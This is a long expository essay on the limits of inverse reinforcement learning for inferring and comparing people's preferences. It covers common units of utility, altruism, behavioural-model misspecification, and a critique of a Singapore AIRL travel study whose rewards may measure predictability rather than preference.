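None of these answers would change if we had misjudged someone's noise scale, because each is a ratio of two utilities for the same person. They disagree because each treats a different quantity as equal between people, and more data on Ana's and Ben's choices would not show which is right. The answer in euros predicts who would pay more for a ticket on the new line. But Ben may be richer, in which case his €12 could matter less to him than €6 does to Ana.

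The range and the standard deviation also depend on which days the researcher includes. If we add a seventh day on which Ben is in hospital, with a utility of −40, his share of the range falls from 0.19 to 0.03, although his commute has not changed.

### A common unit of utility

Caradonna and Raines ask when it is at least consistent to treat several people's utilities as having the same unit. The unit can be a euro if an extra euro always adds the same amount to everyone's utility, but it can also be a change that nobody could buy. A *virtual commodity* is a rule φₜ for changing any situation x by "t units". Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding t units and then t′ more must be the same as adding t + t′ at once. The commodity is a unit for a person's utility u if

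u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every situation and every feasible amount. A group's utilities are comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. For example, the rule might increase the quantity of every good in a bundle by the same percentage, which suits people whose utility rises with the logarithm of what they consume.

For any one person, such a unit always exists, and choosing it fixes her utility function up to an added constant. A group may have no common unit. Under a mild regularity condition, Caradonna and Raines prove that one exists exactly when, in every situation, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. (Equivalently, no weighted sum of people's gradients is ever zero when the weights add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. A person's gradient is the vector that shows how quickly her utility rises in each direction.) If people's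 interests conflict so much that no small change would benefit everyone, they have no common unit, however we rescale their utilities.

The test can detect the noise problem. Suppose Ana and Ben rank everything alike, but the model has halved Ben's utilities because his choices are noisier. Any change that adds 1 to Ana's utility then adds 0.5 to Ben's, so their estimated utilities have no common unit. Doubling Ben's utilities would give them a common unit. The theory assumes situations that vary smoothly, such as quantities of goods or probabilities, so a researcher could not apply the test directly to a list of 96 activities.

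Passing the test doesn't settle the comparison, because several common units may exist. Suppose Ana and Ben face lotteries over €0, €50 and €100. If €0 has a utility of 0 and €100 a utility of 1, €50 has a utility of 0.8 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. One possible unit is the value of moving probability from €0 to €100. In this unit, €100 is worth 1 to both, and €50 is worth more to Ana. Another unit is the value of moving probability from €0 to €50. In this unit, €50 is worth 1 to both, but €100 is worth 1.25 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Both units are legitimate common measures, so who gains more from the same money depends on which one is used.

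Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known ways of combining people's preferences differ only in the choice of unit. If the unit moves probability from the worst prize to the best, the resulting rule adds up range-normalised utilities. Moving probability in other directions gives the weighted sums of expected utilities associated with Harsanyi. A unit that stretches every lottery away from the worst prize gives the Nash rule, which multiplies people's expected utilities, each measured as a gain over that prize. In a sufficiently diverse population, the only other possibilities are mixtures of these rules. A researcher still needs economic or moral reasons to pick one.

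Measuring everyone's utility in euros does not guarantee a common unit either. In one of their examples, a government must choose between two taxes that raise the same revenue from three households, one of which has twice the income of each of the others. The first tax falls on the good the richer household mostly buys, and the second on the good it buys less of. If we measure each household's utility by the money it would need, at fixed prices, to be equally well off, the first tax does more harm, with a loss of 1.55 against 1.31. But these money measures fail the test for a common unit. Their logarithms pass it, and by that measure the second tax does more harm, with a loss of 0.88 against 0.65. The logarithms count proportional losses, so the richer household's larger spending no longer gives it extra weight.

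A common unit of utility can support the claim that Ana gained more than Ben, but not that she is better off or feels more satisfied than he does, because the constant in each person's utility is still arbitrary.

### Rewards that include other people's

Adding or comparing people's rewards is also harder when they care about each other. The father who got up at three in the morning did it partly for his child, so the rewards inferred from his choices will include some of the child's interests. If we add his total to the child's, we count those interests twice.

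Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two parts. For two people, their model gives person i the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ rₖ

where rᵢ is i's own reward, rₖ is the other person's, and λᵢ is i's *altruism*. At λ = 1 she weighs both equally, at 0 she ignores the other person, and at −1 she wants to harm the other as much as she wants to benefit herself. In larger groups, λ multiplies the average of the others' rewards.

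Suppose Ana often passes ingredients to Ben. She may enjoy passing them, or she may want Ben to cook because he loves it. If she stops when she works with Carl, who doesn't care about cooking, her concern for Ben becomes the better explanation. New partners also behave differently, which changes the results of Ana's actions. That change helps in the same way as observing one person in several environments.

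Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the data determine each person's altruism exactly, and their own rewards up to a constant, if each person appears in two groups that differ enough in how others' behaviour changes the consequences of each action. The proof assumes that people know one another's rewards, that each person has the same altruism λ towards everyone else, that everyone shares one noise scale, and that people respond to one another in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by being the only one to change policy.

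They tested several methods on simulated agents, giving each method the same number of demonstrations whether these came from one group or several. Errors are scaled so that random guessing scores 1. In random three-player games, their best method had an error in altruism of 0.02 with several groups and 0.35 with one. A second method, which assumes equilibrium behaviour, did well even with one group, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.04 for several, but it was less reliable in four-player games.

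In a simulated kitchen, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. The researchers inferred each chef's own rewards, then built an artificial partner that valued the chef's reward as well. Inferring the chefs' own rewards from all three pairs gave an error of 0.02, compared with 0.23 from one pair. With an older method that learned from a single pair, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef worse off, because the partner was promoting rewards that the chef didn't have.

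The estimates of altruism assume a shared noise scale. Suppose Ana and Ben each care about the other as much as about themselves (λ = 1), but Ben's choices are twice as noisy as Ana's. The model then infers rewards for Ben that are half as large as they should be. To explain how readily Ana helps him, it estimates her λ as 2, while it estimates his as only 0.5, so Ana looks generous and Ben rather selfish. Observing Ana with Carl could expose the error if his choices are as noisy as hers, because her λ towards him would come out as 1. But this works only if she cares about Ben and Carl equally.

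## What inferred rewards contain besides preferences

Factors other than noise can also create false differences in inferred reward. IRL relies on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how agents turn rewards into choices. In the softmax model, the agent knows where each action leads, can take every action on the researcher's list and considers all the later consequences. If any of these assumptions is false, the fitted rewards change to compensate for the error.

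### How other causes enter the reward

Suppose 100 new recruits have the same rewards as the office worker, −1 for staying at 17:00 and 2 for finishing the report at 17:15. On their first evening, they all wrongly believe that the building closes at 17:15. They see no benefit in staying, so only 27 of them do. A researcher who assumes that they knew the real closing time infers a reward of −2.9 for staying at 17:00 to explain why so few waited to finish the report. Once the recruits learn the real closing time, 71 per cent will stay, but the researcher's model will still predict 27 per cent.

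Limited planning can produce the same data. Recruits who know the closing time but plan only a quarter-hour ahead would also stay 27 per cent of the time, and the model would again infer −2.9.

An inferred reward can be too small if the researcher doesn't know that an option was sometimes unavailable. Suppose a guard clears the floor at 17:15 on one day in five. The office worker then stays on 70 per cent of days instead of 88, and the inferred reward for finishing the report falls from 2 to 0.87. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, showed that mistakes about which options an agent has can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

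Inferred rewards can also reflect a person's sense of duty, even when the model predicts well. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who splits a sum of money equally because she feels responsible for the outcome. She would prefer someone else to decide to give her everything. But if she can hand the decision to that person, she feels responsible for that choice too, so she makes the decision herself and splits the money. A model fitted to her choices gives the equal split the highest reward, which correctly predicts what she will do but not what she would like others to do for her.

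External rules can also look like preferences in an inferred reward. A nurse who may not leave until her replacement arrives will seem to enjoy staying until the end of every shift. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* estimates such rules separately, but Lazzati and Metelli describe its goal as learning the constraints when the reward is already known.

Habit can look like a strong preference. Suppose a new route would save a driver ten minutes, but she takes her old one on 90 per cent of days without thinking about it. If each minute of driving has a reward of −0.1, a model fitted to her choices needs a bonus of 3.2 for the old route, as if using it were worth 32 minutes of her time. Tran and colleagues list habitual plans and omitted memory among the things that can make a model's state incomplete.

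Omitting a state variable can reverse an inferred preference. Suppose the woman in the Saturday example always goes to the park when it is dry and to work when it rains, and it rains on 73 per cent of Saturdays. A model that leaves out the weather assigns work a slightly higher reward than the park, even on dry days.

Inferred rewards can also include attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman turns down an even chance of €150 or nothing and takes a guaranteed €50. A model in which reward equals money and she maximises her average reward predicts that she will gamble, because the gamble is worth €75 on average. The model can fit her choice only if it includes a penalty for gambling of more than €25, say €30. If all the amounts then increase tenfold, the model predicts that she will gamble, since €750 minus €30 is more than €500. But if her utility is the square root of the money, she will refuse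 again.

### Preferences and irrationality

Inferring people's beliefs and biases along with their rewards would solve this only if the rewards could be separated from the beliefs and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't be done from behaviour alone, even by preferring simple explanations.

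They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The recruits' behaviour is compatible with a far-sighted planner and a reward of −2.9 for staying at 17:00, and also with a short-sighted planner and a reward of −1.

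Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. Observing the person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but not the ambiguity about the planner. This could be serious for an assistant acting on the person's behalf, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible result, at least half its maximum possible value.

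Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any compatible pair produces the policy once we apply the planner to the reward, which takes very little code. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy:

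- a planner that ignores rewards and always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

A preference for simplicity therefore favours these pairs at least as much as the true one. It also can't distinguish a person who sensibly pursues what she wants from one who wants the opposite and always acts against her wishes. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

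Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must contain many details of human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such differences. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures and within one person over time.

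They conclude that researchers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the true pair would be the shortest in some languages, but someone would have to build the answer into the language. A stronger objection is that they only conjecture that realistic pairs are complex. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the simplicity rule can't single out the true pair, because the pair with reversed signs would still be about as simple.

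Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited time, memory and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. Even if it worked, it would support their conclusion, because it is a normative assumption that people use their limited minds well.

Rohin Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the planner from data in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that this approach met significant practical challenges. The approach also doesn't refute the argument, because it needs extra assumptions, such as that people are close to noisily rational.

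The most promising reply is to use evidence about how people reach their decisions. The shortest program for a woman's policy may well contain something like her real reward function, but the simplicity rule doesn't determine which part of the program is the reward. Her explanations, or the information she looks up before choosing, could help identify it. Interpreting this evidence still requires assumptions, such as that people usually know and say what they want, but these are much weaker than assuming that every choice is nearly optimal. The argument therefore rules out inferring preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but not with plausible ones that the researcher states openly.

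### Which errors in the behavioural model matter

No behavioural model is exactly right, so researchers need to know which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) use two standards for an inferred reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser one requires only the same optimal policies.

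They study three behavioural models. The first assumes that the agent is a perfect maximiser. The second is the softmax model used so far, in which the agent expects her own future choices to be noisy. The third, the *Boltzmann-rational* model, also makes choices noisy but calculates Q as if all later choices will be perfect. The table combines their results with those of Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

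| Error | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| Wrong noise scale, in either noisy model | The ranking of all policies |
| Noise of a different form, though the best actions are still the most frequent | The optimal policies, if the researcher uses the Boltzmann-rational model |
| Treating an imperfect agent as a perfect maximiser | Nothing guaranteed |
| Wrong discount factor | Nothing guaranteed |
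| Wrong transition probabilities | Nothing guaranteed |
| Small errors in the agent's choice probabilities | Nothing guaranteed, even approximately |

The result for the noise scale concerns one agent at a time, so it doesn't make Ana's and Ben's totals comparable.

Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies, contrary to what they presumed in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, there is no guarantee that the error on this scale will be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. The same is true of the transition probabilities.

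The office example shows when a small error matters. The worker's true discount factor is 0.9. If the researcher assumes 0.95 but gets everything else right, he infers a reward of −1.11 instead of −1 for staying at 17:00. Staying until the building closes is still better than leaving at once by her own discount factor.

Suppose that everyone still in the building at 17:15 receives a bonus worth 20, but staying at 17:00 means missing a lift home and has a reward of −19. At 17:15, finishing the report has a total reward of 22 and leaving has a reward of 20. She makes the same choices as before. If the researcher knows the rewards at 17:15 and again assumes a discount factor of 0.95, he infers a reward of −20.1 for staying at 17:00. With her true discount factor, staying until closing then seems to have a return of −20.1 + 0.9 × 22 = −0.3, so leaving at once looks better, although staying actually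 has a return of 0.8. The same error in the discount factor now matters because the later rewards are much larger.

Small errors in the choice probabilities can also reverse a ranking. If staying has a reward of 0.01 and leaving a reward of 0, a worker facing a single choice stays 50.25 per cent of the time. If the reward for staying is −0.01, she stays 49.75 per cent of the time. A few hundred days of data could easily give the reward for staying the wrong sign. Acting on that mistake would lose her very little reward, but the distance used by Skalse and Abate does not depend on the overall size of rewards, which makes the two cases complete opposites.

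These are worst-case results over very broad sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that some of them may not hold if researchers can rule out enough reward functions in advance without ruling out the true one. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced the errors. Researchers can at least refit their models with several plausible discount factors and check whether their conclusions change. But if all the fits rely on the same false assumption about what the agent knew, their agreement doesn't show that the conclusions are right.

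### Separating reward from attitude to risk

The utility function that Lazzati and Metelli apply to an agent's total reward replaces the usual assumption that agents maximise their average return. The agent instead maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each step and U is the utility function, which increases with the total. A straight-line U gives the usual model. If U flattens out as the total grows, the agent avoids risk, and if it gets steeper, the agent seeks risk. The rewards describe the task, while U describes how the agent feels about uncertain results. The same person could then have one U for many tasks.

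Their method takes the reward as given, for instance in euros, and estimates only U from behaviour. They describe learning both together as the more interesting and challenging problem, and leave it for later work.

Even when researchers know the reward, behaviour in one environment rarely determines U. If a woman takes €50 over an even chance of €150 or nothing, and U(0) = 0, we learn only that U(50) is at least half of U(150). The ratio could be 0.55 or 0.9. If her chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, she will gamble if the ratio is 0.55 but not if it is 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli prove that seeing all the optimal policies in every possible environment would determine U exactly, but real data will always contain far less.

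To test the model, 15 people, described as lab members, were asked what they would do in a five-step decision problem with monetary rewards. They knew all the rules and answered for different situations, including different amounts of money already earned. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount already earned, as the new model allows.

This is good evidence that the usual assumption can fail, even in a small problem. It is weaker evidence that the new model is right, because people's choices could depend on past earnings for other reasons, such as having a target in mind. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers had no independent measure of the participants' attitudes to risk to check the estimated utilities against. They fitted utility functions to the participants' answers and to simulated data, but these tests mainly measured how quickly the algorithm found a utility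 function compatible with the choices.

### Agents who misunderstand a maze

Simulations allow a more direct test, because researchers can give agents known rewards and check whether a model recovers them. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) did this with agents who misunderstand their surroundings. They call an agent's simplified understanding of a situation a *construal*. For example, someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one, and an observer who overlooks her ignorance might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

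They also cite an upper limit on the error such misunderstandings can cause. If the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent's beliefs about the next state are wrong by at most five percentage points, a policy learned by ignoring this mistake can differ in value from one that accounts for it by up to nine times the largest single reward. The highest possible return is only ten times that reward, so the limit does not rule out very large errors from small misunderstandings.

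In the simulations, an agent walked through a maze towards either a pink or a yellow goal. Large dark blocks stood in the way, but some contained lighter squares, called notches, that the agent could walk through. Half of the simulated agents knew this, while the others treated each block as solid. In some mazes, an agent could reach the pink goal only through a notch, so an agent that preferred pink but didn't know it could walk through notches went to the yellow goal.

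Rane and colleagues compared two models. The standard model inferred only the rewards and assumed that every agent understood the maze. The joint model also inferred whether the agent understood notches. Both used data from three mazes for each of the four combinations of preference and understanding.

The two models did about equally well when the agent understood notches. When the agent didn't understand them and preferred pink, it reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The standard model inferred with high confidence that the agent preferred yellow. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, because the agent chose pink in the one maze where it could see a way there.

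This result shows how well the models recover rewards when the researchers know which misunderstanding is possible. The joint model had to infer only whether the agent understood notches. In real data, people can misunderstand their situation in many ways, and a researcher may not think of the right one.

Rane and colleagues then showed replays of the same routes to 100 people. After each one, participants said whether the walker had realised it could pass through notches and whether it preferred pink to yellow. Their answers were much closer to the joint model's than to the standard model's. People therefore seem to account for others' misunderstandings when inferring what others want, although the question about the notches may have prompted participants to consider a misunderstanding.

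### How people infer each other's preferences

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people's everyday inferences resemble those of a choice model. Suppose Alice picks the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich, which is also the only one with a cookie. She may love eggplant, or she may have put up with it to get the cookie.

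The model gives each item a utility, adds up the utilities in each option and predicts choices using a softmax rule with the same noise scale for everyone. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer utilities from observed choices. A choice is strong evidence that someone likes an item if it would be likely for a person who likes the item but unlikely for people in general. Choosing one piece of candy X over four other single candies is strong evidence of liking X. Choosing a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with a single candy is weak evidence, because most people would take the larger bag.

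In the first experiment, participants ranked 47 choices made by different people according to how strongly each suggested a preference for X. The model's predictions agreed with their rankings. In a second experiment, the model predicted which of two choices people would consider stronger evidence of a preference, and it accounted for a result that earlier theories couldn't explain. In a third, participants didn't expect others to be perfect maximisers.

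The experiments test whether the model predicts observers' judgments. They can't test whether those judgments are correct, because the choices came from hypothetical people who had no real preferences. The results fit Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people can interpret each other because they share assumptions about how people choose. One of these assumptions seems to be that others usually, but not always, choose what they like best.

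The participants also compared how strongly different people liked the same candy, without any evidence that those people had the same noise scale. So people readily make interpersonal comparisons, but their agreement with a model that uses one noise scale for everyone doesn't show that people actually share one.

### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) tests inferred rewards on real behaviour at a very large scale. Barnes and colleagues inferred a reward for each road segment from recorded trips, then recommended the route with the highest total reward. They tested these recommendations on trips from earlier or later dates that they had not used for training.

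The reported improvements of 16 to 24 per cent are relative increases in *route accuracy*, the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose from 43 per cent with a hand-tuned system to 50 per cent. Recommending the fastest route matched 39 per cent of trips. These figures don't measure how satisfied drivers were with the routes. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were presumably following a route the app had suggested.

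An example from Nottingham shows how a reward can improve predictions without describing a preference. The map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The existing system therefore penalized the road heavily, but drivers kept using it because the alternative was long and narrow. The model learned a large positive reward for the road, which compensated for the map error. Someone who read this reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers especially liked the road.

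Barnes and colleagues also suggest that people may plan in detail only for the near future. Their most accurate method assumed that drivers consider all paths for the next ten steps and then follow the best one. In a test on nine metropolitan areas, it matched 50.3 per cent of driving trips, compared with 50.1 per cent for a method that considers all paths to the destination. But the difference is tiny, and they counted results as statistically significant at p-values up to 0.122, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The shorter horizon also made training 70 per cent faster, which is a good reason to use it whether or not drivers plan this way.

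Models trained in one region predicted less well in others, which Barnes and colleagues interpret as evidence of local preferences. Local errors in the map data or differences in driving conditions could have the same effect. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will inevitably learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really want.

### Choices and satisfaction

Even a model that correctly accounts for beliefs, constraints and biases would recover preferences, which can differ from satisfaction. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested how often the two differ. They gave people pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater *subjective well-being*, a term that covers happiness and life satisfaction.

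In one scenario, Benjamin and colleagues offered a choice between two otherwise nearly identical jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours. Someone might expect to be happier in the first job but still choose the second, perhaps to support her family.

Benjamin and colleagues found that people usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, with systematic exceptions. Other factors also helped explain the choices, including a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. An exception is therefore not necessarily a mistake, since a person may knowingly give up some happiness for something else she cares about.

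The study compares hypothetical choices with predicted well-being, so it doesn't show how satisfied people would have been. People could predict their well-being wrongly and still choose in line with their predictions. The survey would then show no conflict, even if the option they chose would have left them less satisfied than the alternative.

*What Do People Want?*, a much larger survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, collected over a million stated choices about 126 aspects of well-being from 3,358 people, and asked them to rate their current lives on each aspect. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much people value a one-point improvement in each aspect on a 100-point scale. They then checked these estimates against other measures of preferences. This tests whether the estimates capture what people want, not whether getting it satisfies them.

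Surveys of this kind could also help test inferred rewards. Researchers could fit a model to a person's recorded days and then ask her how satisfied she was with each one. It would be fairest to compare whole days that start in the same state. But if the model ranked the days differently than she did, it could still be right about her preferences, since she may have chosen some days for the sake of her family or career.

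## A travel survey read as utilities and sorted into types

The Singapore study by Liang and colleagues uses inferred rewards in nearly every way questioned in the previous sections. It compares the rewards of different steps, adds them up over whole days, ranks people by their totals and sorts them into types.

The data cover one day for each of 21,936 people, divided into 96 quarter-hours. In each quarter-hour, a person either continues the current activity or starts something else, such as a trip. The adversarial IRL (AIRL) model takes personal traits, such as employment type, as inputs, so a single model covers everyone.

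The trained policy predicted behaviour with an accuracy of 0.804, compared with 0.773 for a model that imitated the recorded actions directly. This improvement may come from the way AIRL trains rather than from better knowledge of what people want. Tran and colleagues explain that one wrong prediction can put a direct imitation model in a situation that never occurs in the training data, where it is likely to make more mistakes. AIRL trains on sequences that its own policy generates, so its training also covers what happens after a mistake. Generative adversarial imitation learning has the same advantage without learning any rewards.

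### From rewards to types and rankings

Liang and colleagues interpreted the rewards in two ways. For the short term, they grouped people by *reward sequence*, the 96 rewards for the steps a person actually took, using *k-means*. This algorithm starts with k typical sequences and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then replaces each typical sequence with the average of the sequences assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

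The researcher has to choose k, the number of clusters. Liang and colleagues used the *elbow method*. They plotted how far people were from their cluster's average for different values of k, and picked the point after which adding another cluster reduced that distance only slightly. This gave four clusters.

For the long term, they added up the rewards in each sequence to get a return, and used the returns to rank days and people. Three findings stand out:

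- Starting to travel has the lowest reward.
- Regular school and work days have the highest returns.
- Women make up 20 per cent of the group with the highest returns and over 70 per cent of the group with the lowest.

Liang and colleagues treat the rewards as preferences and the returns as the utility that people gain from their activities. On this reading, people dislike setting out and gain the most from a regular day at work or school, and women gain less from their days than men. They acknowledge that little research has explored whether inferred rewards agree with people's own perceptions.

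The mathematics of AIRL suggests other explanations for all three findings. These explanations are inferences, not results of the study. They depend on which of AIRL's outputs the researchers added up, and confirming them would require the trained networks.

### Which score did the study use?

Liang and colleagues define their "reward function" as AIRL's full score f, not the reward term g alone. But when they describe scoring people's days, they refer only to "the pre-trained reward network", which could mean f or g. The table shows what each reading would imply.

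| Finding | If the score measures preference | If the score is f | If the score is g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to travel scores lowest | People dislike setting out | Setting out is improbable in most quarter-hours | Shaping may have moved reward from setting out to arriving |
| Regular school and work days score highest | These days satisfy people's preferences best | These days are the easiest to predict | Students and workers may have higher offsets |
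| Women are rare at the top and common at the bottom | Women's preferences are less well satisfied | Women's days are harder to predict | Traits more common among women may have lower offsets |

The paper doesn't report a discount factor either, and the returns depend on it. If the day starts at midnight and γ is 0.99, the last quarter-hour counts 38 per cent as much as the first. If γ is 0.9, a step at 8:00 counts only 3 per cent as much as the first, so the return mostly reflects time spent asleep.

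### If the score is f

As training succeeds, f approaches the log-probability of each action. If someone sets out on two trips a day, a model with no other information about her would give setting out a probability of about 2 per cent in each quarter-hour, for a score of −3.9, and staying put a score of −0.02. A better model would account for when she usually leaves, but even if it gave setting out at 8:00 a probability of 30 per cent, the score would still be −1.2. Setting out would have one of the lowest scores of her day even if she loved every minute of the journey.

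Adding up f without discounting gives the log-probability of everything the person did that day. For example, an office worker who changes activity four times, each with probability 0.4, and carries on with probability 0.99 in each of the other 92 quarter-hours has a return of −4.6. A freelancer who changes activity ten times, each with probability 0.1, and carries on with probability 0.97 in each of the other 86 has a return of −25.6. The difference of 21 means that the freelancer's day was much harder to predict, but it doesn't measure which of them had the better day.

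This could explain why regular school and work days rank highest. Schools and many employers fix people's hours, so a model can predict most of someone's weekday from the fact that she is a student. A student who hates school will get almost the same high return as one who loves it if they keep the same hours.

The same reasoning applies to groups. If the model's probabilities are right, the average return of people with the same traits is minus the entropy of their days, so it falls as their days vary more. Suppose a group of men and a group of women have identical traits apart from sex. Each man is equally likely to have any of 10 different days, and each woman any of 1,000. The men's average return is −2.3 and the women's is −6.9. Women would then be concentrated at the bottom of the ranking even if each had exactly the day she wanted.

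Women's days might vary more for reasons such as part-time work, errands and care for children or parents. Some reflect preferences and others constraints. Tran and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person who seems to prefer staying at home may be looking after a child or have no accessible way to travel. If the score is f, however, the women's position in the ranking depends only on how predictable their days are, regardless of which explanation is right.

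### If the score is g

Using g would avoid the direct link to probability, but in the Singapore model g can depend on the action as well as the state. *AIRL*, the documentation for the econirl software package's implementation of the method, warns that AIRL loses its guarantee when g depends on the action.

Fu and colleagues tested both versions on artificial problems with 16 states and four actions, in which the true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 everywhere else. The version of g that depended only on the state recovered this reward. The version that also depended on the action recovered a shaped advantage function. When the researchers changed where the actions led, a policy trained on that function did only slightly better than choosing at random.

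In the travel survey, shaping could make setting out look unpleasant without changing any predicted choice. Suppose setting out and arriving both have a true reward of 0. With γ = 1, giving every travelling state a potential of −2 changes the reward for setting out to −2 and the reward for arriving to 2. Each completed trip still has the same total. A researcher who looked only at the reward for setting out would conclude that people dislike it, but reading the reward for arriving in the same way would imply an equally strong liking for arriving.

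This kind of shaping doesn't change the totals for whole days, since the two changes cancel, but personal offsets do. Suppose men's and women's returns follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and half the respondents are women. Subtracting 0.05 from every woman's reward in every quarter-hour lowers every woman's return by 4.8 without changing any predicted choice. But women's share of the top fifth falls from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent, and their share of the bottom fifth rises to about 80 per cent.

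This example shows that a gap roughly as large as the one in Singapore could appear between two groups with identical choices and preferences. The standard deviation of 5 is made up, so we can't conclude from it that offsets caused the actual gap.

### What the clusters group together

The four clusters can also depend on shaping, even though sorting people into types, unlike ranking them, does not require saying who is better off. K-means groups people by the distances between their reward sequences, and shaping changes those distances. In the Saturday example, a day at work and a day in the park have the reward sequences (2, 0) and (1, 0), which are a distance of 1 apart. Under the shaped rewards, the sequences are (−1, 3) and (5, −4), which are 9.2 apart. Both sets of rewards predict the same choices, but a clustering algorithm could easily put the two days together under the original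 rewards and apart under the shaped ones.

The example also shows that one person can belong to two clusters, because the woman's reward function is the same every Saturday but her reward sequence depends on where she goes. Even if she and her twin have identical preferences, they may be assigned to different types if the survey records one at work and the other in the park. A respondent who was ill on the day of the survey may be grouped with people who rarely leave home.

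If the rewards come from f, small differences in timing can matter more than large differences in behaviour. Suppose setting out scores −2 and everything else scores close to 0. One commuter leaves at 8:00, another leaves at 8:15, and a third person stays at home all day. Over the morning alone, the commuters' sequences differ in two places, so they are 2.8 apart. Each differs from the third person's in one place, so the distance is 2. K-means therefore treats each commuter as more similar to the person who stayed at home than to the other commuter.

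Interpreting the clusters by employment type is also circular, because employment type is an input to the network and can affect every reward in a person's sequence. Employment type also strongly affects what people do all day, and the sequence contains rewards only for what they did. A cluster made up mostly of students or full-time workers is therefore not independent evidence that members of that group share a distinctive set of preferences.

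The elbow method also does not show that there are really four types of people, because it often suggests a number even when there are no groups. If people are spread evenly along a line, dividing them into two groups reduces the average squared distance from the group's centre to 25 per cent of its original value. Three groups reduce it to 11 per cent, four to 6 per cent and five to 4 per cent. The curve drops steeply and then flattens, so a researcher could choose three or four groups even though every boundary is arbitrary.

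### What the study establishes

The study gives good evidence that AIRL can predict daily activity sequences in this population more accurately than direct imitation can, which is useful for planners who need to simulate a typical day's travel. Liang and colleagues also trained a simpler model to reproduce the policy's choices, and this model provides readable rules about who tends to do what and when. The clusters may conveniently summarize common daily schedules.

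Tran and colleagues reach a similar verdict in their review. They credit the study with turning the policy into readable rules and with examining rewards over short and long horizons. But they point out that a simple model that faithfully reproduces the policy may not describe people's true utility. They also consider it an open question whether the rewards would stay the same after an intervention such as a new train line. More generally, they warn that the raw size of a neural network's reward is not an economic utility coefficient.

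The finding about women may still be worth following up. If women's days really are harder to predict, planners who rely on the model will serve them less well, for example by underestimating demand for trips outside rush hour. This conclusion doesn't depend on how satisfied anyone is.

### Tests using the existing data

The easiest test would compare each person's return with the log-probability that the trained policy assigns to the same day. If the two are almost perfectly correlated, the returns measure predictability. Otherwise, the study probably used g or a discount factor, or training stopped well short of success.

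Liang and colleagues do not report retraining the model with different random *seeds*, which set its starting weights. Doing so would show whether the rankings and clusters depend on chance in training. If the returns come from g, offsets could change between runs and move whole groups of people up or down. But stable results would not show that the rewards measure preferences. If the returns come from f, every successful run should give roughly the same log-probabilities, so the ranking would be stable but still measure only predictability.

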